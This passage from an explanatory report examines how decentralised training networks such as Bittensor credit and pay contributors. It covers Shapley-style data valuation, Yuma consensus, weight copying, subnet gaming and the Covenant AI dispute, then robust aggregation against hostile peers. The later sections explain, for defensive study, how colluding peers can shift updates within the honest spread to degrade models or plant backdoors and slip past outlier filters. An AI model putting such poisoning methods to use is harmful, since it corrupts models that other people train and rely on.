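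The usual shortcut is sampling. The scorer adds the updates one at a time in a random order, records how much each one improves the result, and averages each update's improvements over many orders. With 20 peers and 64 orders, this takes about 1,280 tests. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a scheme for pricing training text, also uses 64 orders, and saves time by training small stand-in models and reusing results for groups that come up again.

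The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. In the example, A's credit is always either 0 or 6, so the estimate from a single order is off by 3. After 64 orders the typical error is 3/8, an eighth of A's pay, and halving it would take 256 orders.

How a network handles these errors also affects who gets paid. *SwarmHarness* (2026), a design for a network of AI agents, sets negative estimates to zero and scales the rest to fit the payment pool. A useless agent can gain from sampling errors but never lose, and a harmful one pays no penalty. If no agent improved the result, all agents share the pool equally.

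Ghorbani and Zou shortened the calculation further by stopping work on an order once the model performed almost as well as it did with all the data, and counting the remaining contributions as zero. Their models were small enough to retrain many times. In one test they looked for mislabelled training examples by inspecting those with the lowest values first. This worked with all three models they tried, whereas leave-one-out did little better than random inspection with two of them.

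They also valued medical records from 22 British health centres. The Nottingham centre's data had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. This may be because age was the best single predictor elsewhere, but in Nottingham the patients with and without a diagnosis didn't differ noticeably in age. So an honest contributor with unusual data can score below zero, and a network that treated negative scores as proof of sabotage would punish that contributor.

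Another approach is to measure how much the data contributes to a simpler model. *ZK-Value* (2026) uses a classifier that labels each item by its most similar training examples, for which a formula can calculate the data's value quickly, and adds a cryptographic proof that the seller can check. But any stand-in measures contributions to a different model from the one the buyer wants.

### Measuring credit during training

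Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining by dividing the credit within each training step and adding up the results. A single step changes the model only slightly, so they can estimate its effect from gradients:

credit for example z = η × (gradient on test text · gradient on z)

η is the step size, and the dot means multiplying the two gradients parameter by parameter and adding up the products. The credit is positive if training on z also lowers the loss on the test text. In a model with one parameter, gradients of 2 and 3 and a step size of 0.01 give a predicted drop in loss of 0.06.

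Calculating a separate gradient for every example would make training much slower, so the researchers recover the products from numbers that ordinary training already computes. On GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter language model, computing the scores added almost no training time, and the estimates were generally within 10% of the actual change in loss. When the researchers removed the text with negative scores and trained again, the model reached the same loss in about 25% fewer steps.

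However, the fast formula scores each example without regard to the others in the step, so a copy earns as much as the original, which is a serious drawback for paying people. In the three-peer example, the peers would again be credited with their values alone: 6, 6 and 4. Wang and colleagues give a more exact version that adds a term to reduce the credit for similar examples, but it about doubles training time.

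Both versions assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train large models with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each parameter's step according to its past gradients. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the fast formula to Adam. With the adapted formula, GPT-2 Small trained at 95% of normal speed and used almost no extra memory. The formula's scores had a correlation above 0.99 with the measured effect of single steps.

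The older formula loses accuracy under Adam but still contains a good deal of information. When Ding and colleagues applied it within a single Adam run, the correlation was 0.84. Their claim that it is ineffective under Adam seems too harsh, because the correlation they cite, about 0.11, comes from comparing separate training runs, one with each optimiser.

A validator in an open network might use the same idea to score all uploads at once, by computing one gradient on test text and multiplying it by each peer's pseudo-gradient. Neither group tested this. The estimate relies on small changes to the model, and a pseudo-gradient in Covenant-72B combines 30 steps, which may be too large a change. Covenant-72B is also about 580 times larger than GPT-2 Small.

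### CLASP: credit in a pipeline

In a pipeline, the three measures don't distinguish good work from bad. Suppose seven peers each hold a different stage of a model and the result is worth 10. No peer can produce anything alone, so each is worth 0 by itself. The model fails if any one of them is missing, so each has a leave-one-out value of 10. The Shapley value splits the total equally, giving each peer 10/7. To measure quality, the network has to compare peers who can replace one another at the same stage.

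Quinque and colleagues proposed a way to do this for their pipeline design, IOTA. They call it CLASP, for Contribution Loss Assessment via Sampling of Pathways. The coordinating program sends each piece of text along a random route, through one peer per layer, and records the route and the final loss. A validator then calculates for each peer

average loss = (sum of the losses on its routes) / (number of its routes)

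A peer that sends bad intermediate results raises the loss on every route it joins, so its average loss is noticeably higher than other peers'. Shapley values inspired the method, but it doesn't compute them. It is better suited to finding bad peers than to dividing pay among good ones, whose average losses should be nearly the same.

The published test is a toy simulation with five layers of five peers each. It trains no model and instead draws losses at random, with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A bad peer on the route raises both figures by 10%. The bad peers were easy to identify in the results. Honest peers in the same layer as a bad one looked better than average, because text that passes through them has avoided the bad peer.

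Under these assumptions, a single bad peer has an average loss of 4.95. Honest peers in its own layer average 4.50, and peers in the other layers average 4.59, since a fifth of their routes include the bad peer. Ten routes would be enough to distinguish the bad peer from the rest. Quinque and colleagues expect real bad peers to raise the loss by much more than 10%. But a careful cheat might raise it by only 0.1%. A validator would then need nearly 30,000 routes to detect the cheating, and training would change the model while it collected them.

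CLASP also assumes that the reported losses are accurate and that peers in different layers don't collude. The peers in the last layer compute the losses, so Quinque and colleagues suggest spot checks, or having those peers submit enough of their output for validators to recompute the loss. If colluding peers shared what they knew about routes, one of them could spoil only the text that had already passed through a chosen rival. The rival's average loss would then rise by as much as the spoiler's own.

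Macrocosmos left CLASP out of IOTA's first release and has probably not deployed it since. *Scoring, Rewards & Kicking*, Macrocosmos' current guide to IOTA's scoring, describes different checks. Validators examine each peer's forward-pass results for consistency over time, agreement with other peers in the same layer, and signs of faked work. A peer's pay depends on its share of the total score in its run. The checks test whether the work looks genuine but don't measure how much it improved the model.

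IOTA's recent history may explain why CLASP was not a priority. According to Macrocosmos, the permissionless launch in June 2025 collapsed almost immediately under technical overload and attacks, and the company spent most of the next year on controlled experiments with smaller models. The company itself rented the 48 chips for the Orion-100B run, so it had no outside contributors to pay.

### Early work and later effects

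None of these measures settles how to compare early work with late work. Loss falls fastest at the start of training. Suppose it drops from 10 to 4 in the first tenth of a run and from 4 to 2.5 in the rest. Paying by the drop in loss would give 80% of the money to the peers who did the first tenth of the work. Yet each later round uses as much electricity as an early one and may matter more to users, as Covenant-72B's late gain on MMLU suggests.

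The value of data also changes during a run. Wang and colleagues tracked how different kinds of text affected GPT-2's loss on a mathematical passage. General web pages helped for the first few steps, then did slight harm, and finally had almost no effect. Scientific papers became by far the most valuable source. A peer's credit can therefore depend on when the protocol assigned it a slice of data.

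Gauntlet ranks peers against others in the same round, so it mostly avoids having to compare early work with late work. The split of rewards between the two then depends on how many tokens the network issues in each period and what they are worth, not on anyone's contribution.

*Rethinking Data Value* (2025) instead restricts the Shapley average to orders that match how people built the model. If A uploaded before B, only the orders with A first count, so A gets 6 and B gets 0. This would also stop copiers from profiting if the network reliably records who uploaded first. But when peers in a round honestly do similar work, the rule would reward whoever uploads first, which gives peers a reason to cut their training short.

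Effects that appear only after training are even harder to credit. Every measure here is based on v, the score on some test, so none can account for anything the test leaves out. A backdoor that the LossScore misses also goes unpunished under the other measures, and useful skills that nobody tested go unrewarded. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) notes that scoring during training doesn't work when people choose the test only afterwards. Wang and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints so that someone can approximate the scores later. A network could use those scores to correct payments only if it had held back some of the money, since a pseudonymous peer can take its tokens and leave.

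## How Bittensor pays for training and how participants have gamed it

Bittensor pays for training long before anyone can tell how good a model will be. By default, it pays each subnet's participants every 72 minutes, based on the scores that validators have posted by then. A peer's income depends on those scores and on the market price of the subnet's token, and participants have found ways to influence both.

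### From new tokens to a peer's pay

Bittensor's blockchain adds a block of entries every 12 seconds and creates half a unit of its main currency, TAO, each time. That comes to about 3,600 TAO a day. Each subnet also has its own currency, called alpha, and a pool in which people can exchange alpha for TAO. Bittensor's *Emissions* describes how the blockchain divides the new TAO among these pools, where it supports the price of alpha. Participants get their pay in newly created alpha, up to one per block for each subnet, or 360 every 72 minutes. The standard split is:

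| Recipient | Share | Alpha per 72 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subnet owner | 18% | 64.8 |
| Peers | 41% | 147.6 |
| Validators and the people who stake with them | 41% | 147.6 |

Owners may now choose a different split, as long as peers get at least 33% and validators at most 50%. In a snapshot from August 2026, one alpha of subnet 4 traded for 0.0566 TAO, so the subnet's peers earned a total of about 8.4 TAO every 72 minutes.

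### Yuma consensus, step by step

Validators can score the same peer differently, and a validator may own some of the peers it scores. In *Incentivizing Intelligence* (2022), Steeves, Shaabana and colleagues worried about "cabals", groups whose members give one another high scores and contribute nothing. They proposed giving most of the reward to participants who had positive scores from holders of more than half of the stake. Bittensor's current formula, Yuma consensus, also relies on majority support but caps the value at which each score counts.

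Each validator divides a total score of 1 among the peers. For each peer, the blockchain finds

consensus = the highest score w such that validators with at least half of the stake gave the peer w or more

and cuts any higher score down to that level. Bittensor illustrates this with three validators and three peers:

| | Stake | Peer A | Peer B | Peer C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Validator 1 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
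| Validator 2 | 35% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Validator 3 | 25% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Consensus | | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Share of the peers' pay | | 26.1% | 41.0% | 32.8% |

For peer A, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Only validator 1, with 40% of the stake, gave A as much as 0.60. Validators 1 and 2, with 75%, gave it at least 0.20, so the consensus is 0.20.
2. The blockchain clips validator 1's score from 0.60 to 0.20 and leaves the other two alone.
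3. It multiplies each clipped score by the validator's stake and adds up the results: 0.40 × 0.20 + 0.35 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.175.
4. The same sum is 0.275 for B and 0.220 for C. The total is 0.670, and A's share is 0.175/0.670, or 26.1%.

Without clipping, A would have received 33.5%.

Validators earn their part through bonds, which record how much of the support for each peer came from each validator:

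new bond = (validator's stake × its clipped score for the peer) / (the same product, added up over all validators)

bond = 0.1 × new bond + 0.9 × old bond

dividend = the sum, over all peers, of bond × the peer's share of the pay

Validator 1's new bond with A is 0.08/0.175, or 46%. Bonds move a tenth of the way towards their new value with each update, so a change takes about eight hours to get halfway. Once bonds have settled, a validator's dividend is proportional to its stake multiplied by the total of its scores after clipping. Clipping reduces that total from 1 to 0.60 for validators 1 and 3, and to 0.80 for validator 2. Validator 2 therefore earns 41.8% of the dividends with 35% of the stake, while validator 1 earns 35.8% with 40%, and validator 3 earns 22.4% with 25%.

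Bittensor intends bonds to reward validators who recognise good peers early. But under the default settings, the blockchain also uses the clipped scores to calculate bonds. If a small validator is the only one to back a promising newcomer, that score is clipped to zero, and the validator builds no bond with the newcomer until validators holding half of the stake also back it.

### What collusion earns

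Suppose validator 1 secretly owns peer A and gives it the full score of 1. The blockchain clips this score to 0.20, but A's share of the peers' pay still rises from 26.1% to 36.8% because B and C have lost validator 1's support. Validator 1 loses more than this on its own dividend, which drops from 35.8% to 16.8% of the validators' pay. Peers and validators receive equal total pay, so validator 1's combined share falls from 31% to 27%.

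Colluders with a majority of the stake do much better. If validators 1 and 3, who together hold 65% of the stake, give all their weight to A, A gets all the peers' pay and the two validators get 90% of the dividends. Validator 2 is penalized for disagreeing with them, even though it scored honestly.

Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* claims to offer protection only if honest validators hold most of the stake. In its simulations with 512 participants, honest validators with 70% of the stake also needed honest peers to supply at least about three quarters of the useful work to keep their position.

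Yuma consensus also compares validators' scores only with one another. If all the validators run the same scoring program and a peer exploits a flaw in it, they will agree on the wrong score, and the blockchain won't clip it.

### Validators who copy their scores

Testing peers is expensive. On the Covenant-72B subnet, a validator needed hardware that could run a 72-billion-parameter model. Bittensor publishes validators' scores so that anyone can check the payments, but this also lets a validator skip the tests and copy other validators' scores. This is called weight copying because Bittensor calls the scores weights.

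Copying can pay better than honest work because dividends depend on agreement. Suppose validator 3 in the example stops testing and submits the latest consensus, scaled up to add to 1. If the other two don't change their scores, its share of the dividends rises from 22.4% to 29.0%. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* acknowledges that large copiers used this strategy and earned more per unit of stake than any honest validator. In the worst case, most validators copy, and the whole subnet's scores depend on the few who still test.

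Bittensor uses commit-reveal to deter validators from copying each other's scores. Validators submit encrypted scores, which a time lock opens after a set number of payment periods, and the blockchain uses them only after that. A copier sees only old scores. If peers' performance has changed in the meantime, the copied scores disagree with the new consensus and the copier earns less. Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0* dates version 3 to December 2024. Subnet owners decide whether to use commit-reveal and how long to hide the scores.

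The method depends on peers' rankings changing quickly. Bittensor concedes that "nothing can prevent weight copying" if they are too static. This is a problem for training subnets. Gauntlet, the scoring system behind Covenant-72B, for example, rated peers on their record over many rounds, so a reliable peer's score probably changed little in 72 minutes.

Copying is probably a worse problem on Teutonic, the contest that replaced Covenant's training run, because all the pay for peers goes to the current best model. In the 70-day contest that Dendrite Holdings reported, the winner changed about once every eight hours, or about every seven payment periods, so a copier using information one period old would name the right winner about six times out of seven. Hiding the scores for longer would make copying less accurate, but it would also delay payment, often until after the winner had lost its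 place.

Commit-reveal also does nothing about validators who share their scores privately.

### Who holds the stake

Yuma consensus needs an honest majority by stake, so it is easier to subvert when a few wallets hold most of the stake. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analysed daily records of 121,567 wallets on 64 subnets, from March 2023 to 12 February 2025. The richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake on the median subnet, and less than half on only three subnets. On more than half of the subnets, a coalition of under 1% of the wallets could have controlled a majority of the stake.

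Most of these wallets belonged to peers, who don't need much stake, so the figures for validators alone are more informative. On the median subnet, the top 1% of validators' wallets held 66% of validators' stake. Lui and Sun also calculated a standard concentration index, the sum of the squares of everyone's shares. The median for validators was 0.06, equivalent to about 17 validators of equal size. Nine of those would form a majority, or fewer if their sizes were unequal, and one person could own several of the wallets.

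Lui and Sun conclude that stake determines rewards far more than performance does. Under the reward formula, a validator with twice the stake and the same scores earns twice as much. For peers, Lui and Sun found a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 between stake and rewards, but only 0.1 to 0.3 between performance and rewards.

The evidence on peers is weaker than it looks. A peer's own stake is not in the formula for its pay, so the correlation may simply mean that successful peers leave their earnings staked. Lui and Sun measure performance by trust, which Bittensor defines as the fraction of a peer's score that remains after clipping. Trust therefore measures how far validators agree about a peer, not how good its work is. A mediocre peer has perfect trust if every validator gives it a score of 0.05.

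Lui and Sun propose capping the stake that counts for any one wallet, so that a majority would require more wallets. But a large holder could respond by splitting its stake among several wallets.

### How subnets inflated their share

On 13 February 2025, the day after Lui and Sun's data end, Bittensor introduced the alpha tokens in an upgrade called dynamic TAO. Until then, the 64 largest validators decided how to divide emissions among the subnets. Under dynamic TAO, each subnet's share depended on the market for its token.

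The upgrade also changed who has influence within a subnet. A validator's voting weight is now

alpha staked on the subnet + 0.18 × TAO staked on the network as a whole

In a new subnet, little of the subnet's own token, alpha, exists, so large holders of TAO have most of the votes. Control gradually passes to alpha holders as the supply of alpha grows. Bittensor's *Emission* lists about 100 days as the planned time for TAO and alpha to reach equal weight. Lui and Sun expected the upgrade to materially affect concentration, so their figures may not describe Bittensor as it is now.

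Bittensor has changed the rule for dividing TAO among subnets several times since then, partly because subnets learned to exploit it.

| Period | What determined a subnet's share | How a subnet could inflate it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February to November 2025 | The price of its token | Push up the price and collect the extra emissions while it lasts |
| November 2025 to June 2026 | The net flow of TAO into its token | Buy back its own token, or stop paying peers, who might sell |
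| Since June 2026 | The average price of its token, with a penalty for withholding peers' pay | Keep the price up for longer, because the average moves slowly |

TAO Daily's *dTAO Demystified* describes the first of these tricks. The second rule had a worse side effect. It let a subnet increase its emissions by paying its peers less. According to FalconX's *State of Bittensor*, 67 of 128 subnets were withholding, or "burning", at least 99% of their peers' pay on 16 April 2026, and only 20 were withholding none. Some of those subnets may have been inactive or under repair, but the rule gave working subnets a reason to withhold pay too.

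The blockchain's own support for subnets also distorted the second rule. Bittensor put TAO into subnets' pools and bought their tokens, but at first it did not subtract this support when measuring demand. Subnets with high emissions therefore got a hidden boost from their own rewards. TAO Daily's *Why NetTaoFlow Could Reshape Subnet Competition* describes a fix that subtracts the blockchain's net contribution from each subnet's flow.

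In June 2026, Bittensor went back to prices. It now multiplies a subnet's price by the proportion of peers' pay that the subnet actually hands out, so one that withholds 99% keeps only a hundredth of its weight. On 27 July it added what Taostats' *Tao Emission* calls a gate, which moves emissions from weaker subnets to stronger ones:

proportion that passes = 1 / (1 + (θ / share)³)

Here θ is by default the share of the 32nd-ranked subnet. A subnet with that share keeps half of its weight, one with twice the share keeps 89%, and one with half the share keeps 11%. The blockchain then scales the results to add up to the full emission.

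In a training subnet, good work on the model therefore raises peers' income only if traders also value the token. LossScores determine each peer's share of the money but not the total.

### Subnet 9 and IOTA

On Macrocosmos's subnet 9, peers at first trained complete models on their own, and the peer with the best model received all the reward. Quinque and colleagues report that these peers produced models of 700 million to 14 billion parameters, some of which predicted text better than GPT-2 Large and Falcon-7B, two older models from conventional developers.

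The rule also encouraged what Quinque and colleagues call model hoarding. Rivals can build on any model that a peer publishes, so publishing its best one gives them the benefit of all its training. A peer that is well ahead is better off releasing a model just good enough to win and holding back a stronger one until somebody catches up. The network then pays the peer without getting its best model.

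IOTA, the pipeline design that replaced this contest in 2025, pays peers for each unit of work that passes a validator's checks. This removes the reason to hoard, because a peer's pay no longer depends on having the best model. But a pipeline gives attackers many more ways to disrupt other peers' work.

Macrocosmos aimed to train a 15-billion-parameter model in five pipeline stages when it launched IOTA publicly in June 2025, but the launch failed because of overload and attacks. The company gives no details of the attacks, so their share of the blame is unclear. In July, it cut the test model to 1.5 billion parameters in three stages. It ran more than 700 controlled experiments on this smaller model between August 2025 and April 2026, and says it rebuilt every part of the code.

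Orion-100B, a 100-billion-parameter model, followed in 2026. It ran across 16 stages, with three machines at each stage, in five American data centres. Training averaged about 65% of the speed of machines in one place, which is fast for ordinary internet connections. Macrocosmos stopped the run after about two days to save money. By then the model had trained on 1.1 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what Covenant-72B trained on.

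The run had no outside contributors, so it did not test whether the payments or checks work against untrusted peers. The company plans to admit such peers after testing mixed hardware and cheap machines that a cloud provider can reclaim at short notice. It does run Train at Home, an open network on Bittensor that uses the same technology, but says the network needs more work before it can train large models acceptably.

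### Exploits and repairs on subnet 3

The peers on subnet 3, where Covenant AI trained its models, looked for weaknesses in the scoring too. Some built up good ratings and then stopped working, and somebody found that oversized updates could disrupt the whole subnet. Fixing such flaws takes a developer who can change the rules quickly. Crucible Labs, which runs validators on Bittensor, has published a procedure for handling exploits. The subnet's owner pauses registration, fixes the flaw, and documents both the exploit and the fix. Validators then judge whether the fix is good enough.

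The procedure is sensible, but it requires a central owner to act in an emergency. If the owner leaves, someone else has to take over, as happened on subnet 3 in April 2026.

### The dispute over Covenant AI

On 9 April 2026, about a month after Covenant-72B was announced, Covenant AI's founder Sam Dare said the company was leaving Bittensor. Three people, known as the triumvirate, hold the keys needed to upgrade Bittensor's software. According to The Block, Dare's central claim was that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controls this group and makes changes whenever he likes.

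Dare also accused Steeves of four specific actions against Covenant, and The Block reported Steeves's replies the next day.

| Dare's allegation | Steeves's reply |
| --- | --- |
| He suspended emissions to Covenant's subnets | He has no power to do so |
| He took away Covenant's control of its chat channels | He briefly stopped Dare from deleting criticism, then restored the ability |
| He shut down Covenant's subnet infrastructure | He did not know what this referred to |
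| He sold tokens publicly to put pressure on the company | The sales were under 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams |

The two accounts of the emissions conflict less than they seem to. In April 2026, a subnet's emissions depended on the flow of TAO into and out of its token, so a large holder could reduce them by selling, without any special power over the blockchain. Steeves confirmed selling some of his tokens in Covenant's three subnets. He said the subnets were not running and were withholding nearly all their peers' pay, and that his sales affected emissions in the same way as anyone else's. The Block gives no figure for the effect, so it is unclear whether the sales did serious damage.

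Steeves did not respond to the broader charge that he controls the triumvirate. Later, in June 2026, Bittensor changed a rule on payouts when a subnet fails. Critics asked who had made the decision and why there had been no wider discussion or vote, according to TAO Daily's *No More Free Lunch on Failed Subnets*. Steeves defended the change, saying that it applied only to future purchases and that tokens the blockchain buys belong to the blockchain. The episode gives the charge some support because it suggests that a small group can change how people get paid, but it doesn't prove that Steeves alone decides.

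A prominent community member also accused Dare of selling subnet tokens worth 37,000 TAO as he left. The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder* noted on 10 April that nobody had independently verified this and that Dare had not publicly addressed it.

Peers lost money regardless of who was right. Subnet 3's token had risen by about 400% in the month before the announcement, then fell by almost 63% in a day. Peers who earned the same number of tokens for the same quality of work had their pay cut by nearly two thirds.

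Steeves responded to the departure with a plan to tie ownership of a subnet to tokens that its team has locked up. Investors would then see well in advance if a team was preparing to leave. The plan might make a sudden exit less likely, but it would also give more power to people who can afford to lock up large sums.

### Subnet 3 as Teutonic

The developer who rebuilt subnet 3 as Teutonic, known online as Const, is Steeves, the co-founder whom Dare had accused of controlling the network. He took over the work of the company that had left. In April, Dare still held the subnet's owner key, and Steeves told people not to buy the token until they had sorted this out, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*.

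Steeves said he had written the original version of Covenant's mechanism and that it was too limited because it pushed all peers towards the same hardware. Teutonic lets them use any hardware, data and training method, as long as the finished model fits the required architecture. Steeves promised a 1-billion-parameter model in a week, a 30-billion-parameter model in a month, and eventually a trillion-parameter one. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run*, a post on a blockchain vendor's blog, gave mid-to-late May 2026 as the date for the trillion-parameter run.

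The 70-day contest that ended on 10 August produced a much smaller model, Teutonic-I. It has 8.6 billion parameters, although Dendrite Holdings markets it as a 10-billion-parameter model. TAO Daily has also reported work on a 24-billion-parameter model.

Teutonic-I's published scores are nevertheless strong, averaging 62.3% over 11 tests, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B, which has eight times as many parameters. On the exam questions in MMLU, Teutonic-I scores 75.3% against 67.1%. But Dendrite Holdings has not named the 12 datasets it used to compare challengers or reported any check for test questions in the training text. Nobody has independently reproduced the scores. Because peers chose their own training data, they could have used text written by stronger models. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether a contest trains models better than Covenant's method of merging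 updates.

Teutonic is better protected against copying than a plain contest would be. To win, a challenger must beat the current model's loss by at least 0.0015, with a wide margin for statistical error, so a copy with trivial changes will almost never pass. After a challenger submits its model, the blockchain helps select the test text from a pool of more than four trillion tokens, so the challenger can't tune the model to the exact samples.

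The rules do not remove the incentive that led to hoarding on subnet 9. Rivals start from the winning model, and the winner again takes everything. A peer whose model is 0.006 better than the current winner could release an earlier checkpoint that is only 0.002 better and save the stronger model to win again after losing its place. Dendrite Holdings doesn't report whether anyone did this.

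## Combining updates when some peers are hostile

Scores and payments affect what a peer can do in later rounds, but they don't undo a harmful update the network has already merged. The merging step therefore has to limit the damage.

A single hostile peer can corrupt a plain average of updates. Suppose five peers send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −100 for the same parameter. The average is −19.2, although four of the five values are near 1. The median, or middle value, is 1.0. The four honest values add up to 4.0, so a hostile peer that knows them can produce any average A by sending 5A − 4. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no weighted average withstands even one hostile peer.

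### Four replacements for the average

In the formulas below, n peers send updates x₁ to xₙ and f of the peers are hostile. The length of an update, ‖x‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter j separately:

resultⱼ = median(x₁ⱼ, x₂ⱼ, …, xₙⱼ)

The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter, but drops the f largest and f smallest values and averages the rest:

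resultⱼ = (sum of the remaining values for parameter j) / (n − 2f)

With f = 1, the trimmed mean drops −100 and 1.1 from the example and returns 0.97. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) showed that the trimmed mean's error is close to the best possible, while the median needs weaker assumptions but has an extra source of error.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, picks one whole update. Each update gets a score:

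score(xᵢ) = sum of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates closest to xᵢ

The rule selects the update with the lowest score. In the example, each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The two updates of 1.0 each score 0.01, those of 0.9 and 1.1 each score 0.02, and −100 scores more than 20,000.

Centred clipping comes from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*. It starts from a guess v, usually the previous round's result, and limits how far any one peer can pull it:

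new v = v + (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ / ‖xᵢ − v‖)

The constant τ caps the size of each peer's pull. Suppose v starts at 0.8 and τ is 0.5. The hostile peer's pull of −100.8 shrinks to −0.5, so v rises to 0.86 after one pass and settles at 0.875 with more passes.

| Rule | Result in the example | Hostile peers tolerated out of 20 | Computation for n peers and d parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
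| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | 9 | Roughly n × d |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | 9 | Roughly n × d |
| Krum | 1.0 | 8 | Roughly n² × d |
| Centred clipping | 0.875 | 2 (the limit of the original proof) | n × d per pass |

Krum needs the number of peers, n, to exceed 2f + 2, where f is the number of hostile peers, but *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a small change that lets it tolerate any hostile minority. In later experiments, centred clipping often worked beyond its proven limit of 10% hostile peers.

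Krum needs little computation compared with training, even for a very large model. With 20 updates of 72 billion parameters each, it compares 190 pairs by computing about 14 trillion squared differences. One peer's training in a Covenant-72B round takes roughly 5 quintillion operations, over 100,000 times as many. Memory is a bigger concern because 20 uncompressed updates stored as 32-bit numbers would fill nearly 6 terabytes, but a machine can process them in pieces.

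Some statistical methods give stronger guarantees when there are many parameters, but Karimireddy and colleagues note that these methods need computation that grows with the square of the number of parameters. For 72 billion parameters, the square is about 5 × 10²¹. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) reports a method that has strong guarantees and runs in close to linear time.

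Robust rules can also do harm when every peer is honest. If an odd number of peers each send +1 or −1 at random, the average tends towards 0, but the median and Krum always return +1 or −1. Karimireddy and colleagues found a similar problem in recognising handwritten digits when each digit was half as common as the one before. Median-based rules reached only 75% accuracy, the share of the two most common digits, because they discarded updates for the rarer digits as outliers.

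Karimireddy and colleagues warn that language data often have this kind of imbalance. The problem is probably milder in Covenant-72B because each update is computed from nearly 12 million tokens, which should make peers' updates more alike.

### Why a minority must be hostile

No rule that uses only the peers' updates can guarantee a good result when half or more of the peers are hostile. If two of four peers send 1 and the other two send −1, the updates are the same whichever pair is honest. The rule must therefore give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one. If the hostile pair sends a million instead, the error can be very large.

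A validator that tests updates on real text has evidence beyond the updates themselves, so it could in principle reject a hostile majority. This makes Gauntlet's LossScore useful, provided the validator is honest.

Even a small hostile minority causes some error. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure it with a robustness coefficient:

κ = worst case of (squared distance from the result to the honest average) / (average squared distance of honest updates from that average)

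When f of n peers are hostile, no rule can get κ below f / (n − 2f). With 20 peers, this minimum is 0.125 for two hostile peers, 0.5 for five and 4.5 for nine.

Krum does considerably worse than the minimum because it keeps one peer's update and discards the rest. With two hostile peers out of 20, its coefficient is bounded between 1 and 6.6. Multi-Krum averages several of the updates with the lowest scores, and if it keeps 18, its coefficient is bounded between 0.5 and 2.6. Engineers already preferred Multi-Krum, but Bareilles and colleagues gave the first proof that it is robust.

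### Attacks inside the honest spread

Honest updates differ from one another because peers train on different samples of text, so an outlier filter will miss a hostile update that stays within the range of honest ones.

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, point out that robust rules limit how far the combined update is from the honest average, but training depends on the update's direction. Suppose three honest peers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two hostile peers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which is an honest peer's value and close to the honest average, but its sign is opposite to the average's, so it moves the parameter the wrong way.

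Krum has a similar weakness. In another of Xie and colleagues' examples, six honest peers send values from 0 to 0.5 and three hostile peers all send −0.1. Krum chooses −0.1 because it favours values that are close to others, and the three hostile values are identical. These attacks become easier late in training because the honest average shrinks towards zero while the differences between peers remain.

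Xie and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with 25 peers. The median failed with 12 hostile peers and Krum with 11, although the proofs for both methods cover those numbers. Earlier tests missed the weakness because their attackers sent very large reversed updates or trained on wrong labels.

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that far fewer hostile peers can do serious damage. The attackers collude to shift many parameters slightly, by about one standard deviation of the honest values. They can estimate that standard deviation from their own data, without seeing the honest peers' updates.

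With 20% of the peers hostile, the accuracy of an image classifier fell from 59.6% to roughly 43% under plain averaging, 33% under the trimmed mean and 20% under Krum. Bulyan, which combines Krum with a trimmed mean, ended at about 29%. Averaging did best because the honest majority diluted the hostile peers' shift, whereas the filters sometimes selected the hostile values and discarded honest ones. But a network can't rely on plain averaging, because one oversized update would wreck the model.

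The same room for deviation lets attackers plant backdoors, as Baruch and colleagues also demonstrated.

A small bias matters because it adds up. Suppose hostile peers shift the merged update by 0.01 in the same direction every round, and random variation among honest peers also shifts it by about 0.01, but in a random direction each time. After 1,000 rounds, the hostile shifts total 10, while the random ones mostly cancel and total about 0.3.

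### Using each peer's history

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this weakness affects every rule that ignores which peer sent which update in earlier rounds. Against such a rule, attackers can keep the model a fixed distance from the best solution, however long training lasts.

They propose that each peer send its momentum, a running average of its gradients:

new momentum = (1 − β) × current gradient + β × old momentum

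Momentum with β = 0.9 averages roughly the last ten gradients. Random differences between honest peers shrink to about a third or less, but a bias in the same direction every round doesn't shrink. The hostile updates then stand out, and a robust aggregation rule can limit their effect. Attackers can make their bias smaller to stay hidden, but this also reduces the damage.

In image classification tests with 25 peers, momentum generally improved all the robust rules. Momentum combined with centred clipping kept accuracy close to that of an undisturbed run when five hostile peers used the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, and when 11 used the one from *Fall of Empires*.

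The open runs already do some of this averaging. A Covenant-72B peer trains for 30 steps before it sends anything, and Gauntlet rates peers on their past rounds. But Gauntlet's record contains test results, not updates, so it wouldn't reveal a consistent bias that leaves the loss nearly unchanged.

History also helps only if peers keep the same identity. If different peers can be hostile in each round, the proof applies to every method, including those with memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants beforehand, perhaps with identification. Permissionless networks don't register participants this way.

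### When peers have different data

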